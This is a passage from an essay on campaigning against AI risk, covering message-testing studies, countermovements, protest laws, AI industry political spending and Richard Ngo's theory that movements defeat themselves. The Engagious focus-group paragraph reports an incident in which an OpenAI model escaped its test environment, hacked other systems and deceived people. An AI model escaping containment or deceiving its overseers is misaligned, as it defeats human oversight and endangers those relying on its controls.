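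The public may also know too little about Stop AI and PauseAI for a radical flank to help. Simpson and colleagues told participants that there were two groups and how they differed, but someone who first hears of the movement against AI risk when a blockade makes them late for work may assume that everyone in it behaves that way.

### Which warnings about AI lead to action?

Many people are already afraid of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (September 2026). Wiblin (2026) points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Campaigners therefore need to know which messages lead people to act, and whether any put them off.

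In a randomised trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments about the harm AI does or might do on 3,467 British adults. It combined several measures of willingness to act into an index. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured action as well as stated willingness.

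In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the lab reports that anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was the emotion most strongly associated with action. People were also more willing to act on current harm and on harm to others they felt responsible for. The lab assigned the arguments at random but couldn't assign feelings, so anger may be common among people who were going to act anyway.

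The lab has some financial interest in the result. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's donors, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. But the lab registered its plan for the trial in advance, which limits how much anyone could shape the outcome. The result also fits how Americans feel about data centres. In a Gallup poll that ZNetwork cites, 71% opposed having one built in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant.

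Messages about extinction also came last in an American test. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 people. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the one that would do most to make them act and the one that would do least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.

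The environment wasn't one of the six themes, so this ranking doesn't contradict the British one. Jobs did much better than in Britain, perhaps because the American test asked people only what would move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way might choose the message about jobs and still not sign anything.

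Each theme also had only three messages, so it is hard to tell a weak theme from a badly worded message. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. One objection is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had a strong effect on Americans even though its subject is just as deadly. The researchers reply that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

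A campaign that recruits people through more immediate worries can lose them once those worries are addressed, as the anti-nuclear group SANE did after the test ban. A campaign against superintelligence that relies on worries about water and electricity bills could likewise lose its supporters if companies build cleaner data centres.

### More worry, but no more signatures

The largest of these experiments separately measured opinion and willingness to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. The rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would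 sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Willing to sign a petition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
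| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than its results. Willingness to sign fell among people who read the optimistic and balanced statements, but not significantly among those who read the pessimistic one. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that warnings about AI discourage people from acting. It does suggest a warning can change what people want from politicians without making them more willing to act themselves.

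The fall came mostly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. They may have found a balanced statement confusing, or concluded that the matter was less urgent than they had thought. This is a problem for campaigners who want to present the evidence fairly.

Only about 3% of the sample signed a petition on the website, far fewer than had said they would, and Battiston and colleagues couldn't trace those signatures back to the statements people had read. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again around two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. The pessimistic statement was about jobs and working conditions, so the experiment didn't test warnings about extinction.

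### Do warnings about extinction backfire?

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about a catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, though politicians may react differently.

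A longer discussion may have a bigger effect than a short message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. But the audience was unusual, since at least half had put the risk at 50% or more before the event. The study also had no comparison group, and people who become more worried may not go on to join a campaign.

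Real incidents may help make the danger believable. In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious held focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. The first version of the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

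For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the message, and small focus groups can't show how large an effect would be in the whole population. Still, the change makes sense, because an executive's warning relies on people trusting the executive.

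Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The final message called for government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". None of the six is a pause, and people who want safety tests may not want to stop development. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

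Stories about particular people can also increase concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a test with 1,794 people in which short stories about AI worried readers more when they had an identifiable victim. It warns that such methods can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

### The missing study of AI protests

In all these tests, people responded to messages in a survey, a focus group or a lecture hall. No published study appears to have measured how a protest about AI affected public opinion. Social Change Lab wrote in its funding appeal on Manifund that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It proposed message tests, interviews with movement leaders and comparisons with older movements, which are useful but wouldn't measure the effect of an AI protest on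 public opinion.

AI protests have so far been too small to study with the rainfall method. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, roughly 0.003% of the city's population. Even if each marcher had been as effective as those in the studies Dickens pooled, the march would have shifted a local vote by about 0.04 percentage points, too small a change for any survey to detect.

The method also needs protests in hundreds of places on one day. The national walkout that Irreplaceable called for 20 October 2026 fits better, because it was due two weeks before the congressional elections. If enough towns took part and somebody recorded attendance, researchers could test whether rain that day predicted how people voted or what they later thought about AI.

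Surveys taken before and after, like those around Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, would suit a single blockade better. They would be useful only if most people had heard of the blockade. They should include, for comparison, people in a region or country where it got little coverage, to allow for the effects of other news about AI. They should also measure support separately for the group that blocked the road, more moderate groups and the policy itself, because support for one can rise while support for another falls.

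## When does a campaign strengthen its opponents?

A campaign can lose ground without changing anyone's mind if it alarms people who already disagree with it. They may organise, raise money and win laws or elections they would otherwise have ignored. This is called countermobilisation, and it can make a movement's opponents much stronger.

### Where countermovements come from

In 1996 David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued that opponents are likely to organise when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten somebody's interests, and the people it threatens find political allies. The risk is greatest when the movement has won something visible that its opponents still hope to reverse. A movement that is making no progress doesn't alarm anyone, and a complete victory may not provoke much opposition either, because opponents see no way to undo it.

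The American anti-abortion movement grew quickly after the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973. When the Court reversed itself in 2022, the abortion-rights movement gained strength, and within six weeks voters in conservative Kansas rejected an anti-abortion amendment by a wide margin. But the anti-abortion movement existed before the 1973 ruling. In 1972 it persuaded New York's legislature to repeal the state's liberal abortion law, which survived only because the governor vetoed the repeal.

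*Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes a similar reaction to the American conservation laws of the 1960s and 1970s. Ranchers and miners in the western states started a movement against federal control of land in 1979, and in 1981 President Reagan put one of its leaders, James Watt, in charge of that land. The movement's successor, Wise Use, grew from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. Several of its national organisations then joined industry coalitions against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, so supporters of the treaty faced an opposition that had already organised over grazing and mining.

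Money affects how long each side lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during fights over policy and after events that drew attention to guns, but gun rights groups had steadier income, so they kept growing for longer and depended much less on dramatic news. A movement that grows mainly after alarming events may start policy fights that opponents with steadier income can sustain for longer.

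Opponents also need someone to tell them they are under threat. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) uses Senate elections to argue that a protest brings out opposing voters when rival organisations warn them that the movement's victory would threaten their interests.

### Laws against protest

A campaign's strongest opponent can be the government. Starting in 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines they blamed for low wages and shoddy goods. The government sent about 12,000 troops, and in 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame punishable by death instead of transportation to a penal colony. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, mostly for other crimes connected with the unrest, including a murder.

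Workers who used legal methods did badly too. Nottinghamshire's stocking makers petitioned for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Commons passed it, but the Lords rejected it in July 1812. In Manchester that summer, constables arrested 38 men at a meeting about parliamentary reform and accused them of administering an illegal oath, but a jury acquitted them. Machine-breaking probably made magistrates more suspicious of any gathering of workers. The Lords might have rejected the stocking makers' bill anyway, since many peers opposed regulating trade on principle and unions had been illegal since 1799.

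In 1999 British activists began a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. They pressured the company and its banks, insurers and suppliers, and some activists used threats and violence. So many firms stopped doing business with the company that the British government had to provide it with banking and insurance.

In 2005 Parliament created offences for interfering with an animal research organisation's contracts and for intimidating people connected with one, punishable by up to five years in prison. No other industry had such protection. Acts that would normally lead only to a civil lawsuit, such as some kinds of trespass, could now be crimes if the aim was to make a supplier withdraw. In 2008 a court imprisoned an organiser of protests against a different laboratory under this law. His supporters said he had done little more than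 run a website and hold lawful demonstrations. He served about 16 months before the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction.

In 2006 the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which covers damage and threats against businesses that use animals and companies that deal with them, but exempts peaceful picketing. In 2009 prosecutors charged four Californians under the Act over conduct that included chanting and chalking slogans outside researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the case because the indictment didn't explain what crime they had committed. Five other activists told a court that fear of the Act had made them give up lawful protest. They lost because the court found that the Act didn't apply to what they wanted to do. So the law discouraged some protest that it didn't prohibit. A jury had also convicted the organisers of the American campaign against Huntingdon under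 an older law eight months before the Act passed, so the new law wasn't needed to punish them.

The campaign also helped create public support for animal research. In Oxford, where activists were trying to stop the university from building a laboratory, a 16-year-old founded a group called Pro-Test. In February 2006, hundreds of people joined its demonstration to defend animal experiments, and the laboratory opened two years later.

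The link between protest and repression is clearest in Britain's Public Order Act 2023. After Insulate Britain blocked motorways in 2021, ministers proposed new offences, but the House of Lords rejected them. Ministers tried again in a separate bill, which Parliament passed after Just Stop Oil staged further blockades. The Act made it a crime to attach oneself to a person or object to cause serious disruption, to carry equipment for doing so, or to interfere with important infrastructure such as main roads. It also let police search people without suspicion in some circumstances and let courts restrict where repeat protesters could go.

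Four days after the Act became law, police arrested six members of Republic, a group that wants to abolish the monarchy, on the morning of King Charles's coronation. Republic had discussed its protest with the police for months, but officers thought the luggage straps around its placards were equipment for locking on. The six, who had nothing to do with blocking motorways, missed their protest. Police released them all without charge and later expressed regret.

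None of this proves that the blockades harmed the climate. Just Stop Oil demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, and the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised one, though the party had reasons of its own. But courts sentenced some of the group's organisers to several years in prison, and the new police powers apply to everyone. Ministers can also extend the infrastructure offence to other industries without a new Act of Parliament. In late 2025 they proposed adding the life sciences, including animal testing, and they could add data centres in the same way.

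### Did *Brown v. Board of Education* backfire?

A movement can provoke its opponents by winning in court as well as by breaking the law. According to the backlash thesis, a ruling that goes far beyond what the public accepts can unite and radicalise the losing side, and so set back the movement that won.

The standard example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the Supreme Court declared racially segregated public schools unconstitutional. Civil rights lawyers had worked towards it for decades. In his 1991 book *The Hollow Hope*, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts can do little to change society without help from politicians, and that victories in court can mobilise opponents. His figures for the South are striking:

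| School year | Black children in the South attending school with white children |
|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1965–66 | 6.1% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

The large increases came after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allowed the federal government to withhold money from segregated schools. By 1967 federal money made up between a sixth and a fifth of school budgets in Mississippi, Alabama and South Carolina.

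*How Brown Changed Race Relations* (Klarman, 1994) argues that *Brown* united white resistance in the South, which had been scattered before 1954. Voters replaced moderate politicians with committed segregationists, who allowed the police to attack peaceful demonstrators with dogs and fire hoses in front of television cameras. In Klarman's account, the pictures turned millions of previously indifferent white northerners into supporters of civil rights, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and then the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Mississippi, the share of eligible black citizens registered to vote rose from 6.7% in 1964 to 59.4% in 1968.

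On this account, *Brown* strengthened the segregationists for about a decade, until their own violence ruined them. The backlash ended up helping the civil rights movement, although black southerners suffered a great deal in the meantime.

Klarman also doubted that *Brown* did much to inspire the civil rights movement, though most scholars think it helped in that way. In a 1955 survey, 60% of white southerners but only 17% of white northerners had discussed the decision in the previous week. *The New York Times* covered civil rights more in 1952 than in 1954 or 1955. These findings are good evidence that the ruling did little to stir white northerners, but much weaker evidence about its effect on black activists, many of whom later said that it had encouraged them.

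It is also hard to know how white southerners would have reacted without *Brown*. They had begun to resist by 1948, when President Truman proposed civil rights laws, and any serious attempt to end segregation would have threatened them. *Brown* may have determined when they organised more than whether they did.

### The public and the organisers

Many people expected gay rights rulings to provoke the same kind of reaction. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues tested this in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015). They defined backlash as a "large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion" against a group or policy after something threatens the status quo. They randomly assigned people to read an invented news story. The story described an Oregon court legalising gay rights measures, the state legislature doing so, or a gay pride parade. A comparison group read about gun control. Everyone then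 reported how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians and whether they supported same-sex marriage.

According to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, the researchers surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013. On 26 June the Supreme Court issued two rulings that favoured gay rights, and within days the researchers asked a new sample the same questions. Neither the stories used in the study nor the rulings turned people against gay rights, even among groups that already disliked gay people.

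A survey taken within days of an event can't detect a reaction that takes months to build. But in Gallup's polls, national support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, through nearly two decades of lawsuits. That rise would be very hard to explain if the lawsuits had caused a lasting backlash.

Shorter reversals did happen. In June 2003 the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex, and the share of Americans who told Gallup that gay relationships should be legal fell from 60% in May to 48% in July. Support took about four years to recover. A definition of backlash that requires a lasting change would exclude this fall, but a temporary fall can do lasting damage if an election comes during it. In 2004 voters in 13 states added bans on same-sex marriage to their constitutions, and most of those bans remained in force for about a decade.

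Those votes also required organisers. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) describe in *Elite Mobilization* how leaders of the Christian right met in June 2003 to plan their response to recent defeats, then worked closely with President Bush's re-election campaign. Bishin and colleagues argue that what journalists call a public backlash is usually the work of such leaders, who look for events that will help them raise money and rouse supporters.

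Their main evidence comes from Iowa, where the state's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in April 2009. Only about 27% of Iowans agreed with the ruling. The following year voters removed three of the judges, the first to lose such a vote in the 48 years that Iowa had held them. If ordinary Iowans had risen up against the court, many of them would presumably have given small sums to the campaign. They didn't:

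| Campaign in Iowa, 2010 | Number of donations or donors | Average amount | Share of money from Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three judges | 6 | $165,142 | 1% |
| Losing challenger for the US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | 60% |
| Winning challenger for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 76% |

The campaign began in August 2010, sixteen months after the ruling. It recruited pastors and reminded religious conservatives to turn over their ballot papers, because the judges' names were on the back. In 2002 about 405,000 Iowans voted for governor but skipped the vote on one of the same judges. In 2010 only 149,000 did, and the drop was largest in counties with many evangelical Christians. Meanwhile, support for same-sex marriage in Iowa rose from 26.8% before the ruling to about 36% by March 2011.

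The donations show who paid for the campaign, but not why people voted as they did. Most Iowans already opposed same-sex marriage, so the organisers only had to get people who agreed with them to vote on the judges. Bishin and colleagues conclude that gay rights groups shouldn't delay their demands for fear of turning the public against them. That seems right about public opinion, but three judges still lost their jobs, so a campaign can suffer badly from organised opponents even while the public is coming to agree with it.

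### The AI industry enters politics

AI companies and their investors have organised quickly. When the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, the large AI companies opposed it, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and prominent Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size rather than by how dangerously people used them. A year later campaigners got a weaker bill, SB 53, which they might not have got without the fight over SB 1047.

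In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees supporting candidates who favour light regulation. Such committees can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in its first year, about 200 times what PauseAI has raised since it began. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees with tens of millions of dollars more.

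The industry's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision after state officials of both parties, child safety groups and musicians objected. A second attempt failed that autumn. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept strict ones. The two main federal safety proposals of 2026, including the draft Anthropic circulated, would also override some state laws.

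This spending has mobilised the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Campaigners who take such help gain a much better-funded ally, but its interests only partly match theirs.

### Hunger strikes, blockades and attacks

Most direct action against AI companies has been peaceful. In September 2025, one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and two others outside Google DeepMind's in London. All three stopped without getting what they asked for. Elliot Callender, who began another strike at Anthropic in November 2026, listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

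AI researchers and local residents protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026). KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from the company, was among them, and that others protested in New York. Police arrested about four people, who had blocked the entrance (The San Francisco Focal, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026).

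A few people have gone much further than protest. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI. The group said it had expelled this person for assaulting another member and had warned the police. In April 2026 an attack on Sam Altman's home damaged a gate but hurt nobody. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the accused man had posted in its public chat forum but had no role in the organisation. Altman later wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives, which many took as a criticism of people who describe AI companies as dangerous.

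In September 2026 about ten people broke windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and damaged a nearby AI company's building. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police questioned one woman and released her. Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about extinction from AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about that risk.

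The AI industry may be partly to blame for anti-tech extremism. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that people become desperate when they hear that AI will inevitably arrive and disrupt their lives. AI risk campaigners also tell people that a disaster is near, so by the same reasoning they could make people desperate too, unless they offer something lawful to do about it.

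No government appears to have passed a law aimed specifically at AI protesters. The earlier cases suggest that a government could pass one quickly if attacks continued, and that it would also affect people who had condemned the attacks. Violence would probably also reduce public support for the movement, as it did for the Democrats in 1968.

### Would the opposition have organised anyway?

AI campaigners are to blame only for the opposition that would not have existed without them. Much of the industry's spending would probably have happened anyway. In the 2024 elections, cryptocurrency companies and their investors put well over $100 million into Fairshake, a similar group of committees. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the largest donors. The companies spent this money to get friendlier rules, even though no mass movement was warning that cryptocurrency might cause a catastrophe.

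Oil companies also organised early. Brulle and Aronczyk record that the American Petroleum Institute began a $2 million public relations campaign in 1946, long before the modern environmental movement. And most of the state AI laws that the industry wanted to block covered issues such as deepfakes and discrimination in hiring, which had little to do with catastrophe. Other groups had campaigned for those laws.

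The opposition may also grow as the industry does, even if campaigners do nothing to provoke it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a bloc of workers, suppliers and investors who defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it.

Campaigns still influence when companies organise and whom they attack. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides in 1962, the chemical industry fought the book and lost. Someone who had helped manage that fight opened a public relations firm for environmental disputes in 1973, and by 1992 it claimed to represent more than 80 of America's 500 largest companies. Leading the Future likewise appeared less than a year after the veto of SB 1047, and it began by attacking the sponsor of another safety law. If the industry would have raised $100 million of the $125 million anyway and the campaign for safety laws prompted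 the rest, campaigners are responsible for a fifth of the total. Nobody knows the real split, but Fairshake's example suggests that the campaigners' share is well under half.

Campaigners are more clearly responsible for some of their ideological opponents. "Effective accelerationism", an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, was named to mock effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Its members often had no AI company to protect but objected to the warnings themselves, and some of their arguments have since reached the White House.

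Campaigners' conduct has more influence on repressive laws than on industry spending. Companies will pay to defend their profits whether protesters are polite or not, but ministers usually need an incident to justify a new offence, and Insulate Britain's blockades gave the British government one.

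## Do movements tend to bring about the opposite of what they want?

Road blockades that led to harsher protest laws are one of many cases in which campaigners helped their opponents. Some critics think movements tend to bring about the opposite of what they want. This is a much stronger claim than saying that movements sometimes backfire.

### Ngo's theory of self-defeat

Richard Ngo, the critic of early AI safety advocates, gives the fullest version of the theory. He calls the effect "pessimization" and describes direct, indirect and perverse kinds.

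In direct pessimization, an enemy works out what would hurt you most and does it, out of revenge, cruelty or a wish to make threats believable. Most opposition to campaigns isn't like this. A company that fights a safety law to protect its profits, for example, harms the campaigners only as a by-product.

In indirect pessimization, a movement supplies ideas or tools to people with other aims. One of Ngo's examples is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. These organisms might destroy the world, and someone who campaigns against them may give a listener the idea of making them. Opponents can also use a movement's argument against it. If campaigners say that higher education makes people more progressive, they give conservatives a reason to cut it. For AI, Ngo's main example is the companies founded by people who were worried about AI risk.

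In perverse pessimization, the movement sabotages itself, and Ngo gives two reasons why it might. One is fear of success, because solving the problem would end the movement's reason to exist, and a solution from outsiders would also suggest that its approach had been wrong. Ngo thinks this helps explain why environmentalists have opposed nuclear power and sometimes even solar and wind farms.

The other reason is that breaking a group's rules can raise a member's standing. Someone who openly defies the group's values and gets away with it looks too powerful to punish. Once enough people know, ambitious members learn to side with the rule-breakers against anyone who complains. Ngo's examples include Gerald Ratner, the head of a British jewellery chain, who called his products "total crap". But Ratner ran a company, and the remark ruined him, so he is poor evidence that defiance helps people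 rise in a movement.

The evidence that activists fear success is also thin. The environmental writer Mark Lynas asks audiences whether they would let a fairy solve climate change with a wave of her wand, and reports that most environmental campaigners refuse. Karpf argues in *The climate movement really does not need Yascha Mounk's advice* that they refuse because they recognise a rhetorical trap.

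Kevin Corcoran made a related argument for Econlib in 2024. He said that as a problem shrinks, people who only wanted to solve it leave, while those who enjoy activism for its own sake stay and insist that things are worse than ever. In the discussion that followed, he cited the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, which moved on to birth defects once polio had almost gone. A reader replied that an experienced charity could reasonably take on a new problem. A bigger weakness of the example is that the March of Dimes did more than almost any other organisation to make its original mission obsolete, by paying for the development and trial of the first successful polio vaccine.

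Ngo has better evidence about AI researchers. His 2026 essay *What just happened?* describes how people worried about safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The researchers saw the method as a step towards keeping AI under control, but it also helped turn erratic language models into popular chatbots. In one OpenAI test, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times as large. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it.

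Researchers often justified such work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Ngo points out that this other person was most likely a safety researcher at a rival company who was saying the same thing. Each of them could be right that their own influence was small, even though the group's influence was large. But Ngo also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He has more hope for the movement to pause or stop AI, because its members have shown more courage than other researchers, but he doubts that they think clearly enough about politics to reliably do good. For example, he worries that they can't tell which strategies would make a dictator more likely to control AI.

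### Rare disasters

Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea give a different reason for worry in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020). Effective altruists often say that the best charities do hundreds or thousands of times more good than typical ones, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons to expect a few enormous successes are also reasons to expect a few enormous failures.

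One of their arguments is that a project's effect is roughly the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes each life, and that multiplying many factors produces a few very large results. This explains why effects vary so much in size, but not why some are harmful. A project does harm only if at least one factor is negative, as when a policy reaches millions of people and leaves each of them slightly worse off.

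Another argument is that a project can crowd out a better one. If a group takes on an important problem and this discourages more capable people from trying, the loss can be as large as the success the group hoped for.

These invented figures show how much a single disaster can matter:

| Number of campaigns | Net benefit of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 |
| 4 | −10 | −40 |
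| 1 | −500 | −500 |

In this example, 95 of the 100 campaigns do good, but together the 100 do a net 310 units of harm. One more success worth 500 units would make the total positive, and Kokotajlo and Oprea don't establish whether the extreme successes or the extreme failures are larger. Their argument is a good reason to look hard for possible disasters, but it isn't evidence that movements usually backfire.

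### The habit of predicting failure

People have been predicting that reform will backfire for a very long time, as the economist Albert Hirschman showed in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988). He developed the lecture into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, in 1991. He found that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for ordinary people and of the welfare state kept making the same three arguments:

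- Perversity: the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Critics of England's Poor Laws said that helping the poor made more people poor, and the American writer Charles Murray said much the same about welfare in 1984.
- Futility: the reform will change nothing that matters, because the deeper structure of society will stay as it is.
- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable that society has already won. Critics of the welfare state, for instance, said it threatened individual liberty and democracy.

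Perversity corresponds to a backfire, futility to a simple failure, and jeopardy to one kind of side effect. Hirschman thought the perversity argument was so popular because it lets critics share the reformers' goal, or pretend to, while opposing everything they do about it, and because it makes critics feel clever.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but thought them much rarer than critics claim. Side effects usually cancel only part of a benefit. Some drivers may take more risks when they wear seat belts, for example, but total deaths are unlikely to rise. Some policies also leave little room for a perverse response. Hardly anyone would blind themselves to qualify for a disability payment. In Colombia, Hirschman kept reading that a 1936 land reform had only led landowners to evict their tenants. He checked the historical record and concluded that the law had done a fair amount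 of good.

These arguments and examples don't show how often movements bring about the opposite of what they want. Hirschman also expected governments to notice perverse effects and correct them, though this took about fifty years in the case of American environmental review.

People who habitually predict failure are sometimes right. Edmund Burke warned in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in tyranny, and the Terror began three years later. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that evidence sometimes supports these three objections but that they are often pure speculation. If someone predicts perverse effects from every reform, we learn nothing about the next reform from their prediction. Such a prediction is worth taking seriously when the critic can say who will respond badly and why, as with the forest owners who felled trees before woodpeckers arrived.

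Believing a false prediction of this kind can also do great harm. In 1834 Parliament accepted the argument that relief was creating poverty, and tried to make people enter harsh workhouses to get help. The results were so cruel that, in Hirschman's account, they discredited the argument for decades.

### Ordinary failure in hard conditions

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* accepts that movements sometimes do terrible damage but argues that this needs no special theory. Activists work against strong opponents, so a mistake that would be minor elsewhere can wipe out all their gains. The Bolsheviks, for example, removed a small ruling class and created a smaller and more tyrannical one. The essay attributes this to Russia's long history of such rule, the Bolsheviks' errors about economics and power, and Stalin's opportunism. It still judges the Bolshevik revolution worse than the average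 revolution that might have happened instead.

Some mistakes are also hard to avoid. Suppose a group wants to stop an oil company from building a refinery on wetlands. Its possible allies are people worried about the climate, wildlife lovers, people who like the countryside, neighbours who dislike noise, and people who hate big companies. The group may need all five to save the wetlands, even though the people who like the countryside may later fight a solar farm too.

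According to the essay, critics should therefore compare a movement with its likely replacement, not with a flawless version of itself. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to make because the replacement is also hypothetical, and a movement's defenders can easily imagine one that is worse.

In reply, Ngo agreed that people could use his concept to demoralise anyone who attempts something difficult, and said that it shouldn't by itself tell anyone what to do. He accepted that this objection was similar to his own criticism of writers who compare real institutions with an imaginary perfect world. He said it should count against the theory if he can't describe the mechanisms more precisely. He also said that activism isn't very different from other high-stakes work, and that law firms probably betray their stated values often too. That may be his most important concession, because it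 leaves little reason to expect movements to backfire more than other organisations do.

### Which campaigns do critics choose?

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) used environmentalism as a warning to people who work on AI safety. He blamed it for blocking nuclear power, clean energy projects, geoengineering, housing and Golden Rice, and for the effects of campaigns against population growth in poor countries. He feared that AI safety advocates could do comparable harm, for instance by concentrating power over AI or making it harder for companies to use safety techniques. He asked his audience to discount his claims by about 20%, and credited environmentalists with steering money into solar power. He later admitted that he had been sloppy to say without qualification that they had "caused" climate change.

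His list leaves out cleaner air and water. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The agency was judging a law it enforces, and activists were only one reason Congress passed it. But if activists deserve a tenth of the credit, their share of the projection is 23,000 deaths prevented that year, about 20 times the highest yearly estimate by Jarvis and colleagues of deaths from Germany's nuclear closures.

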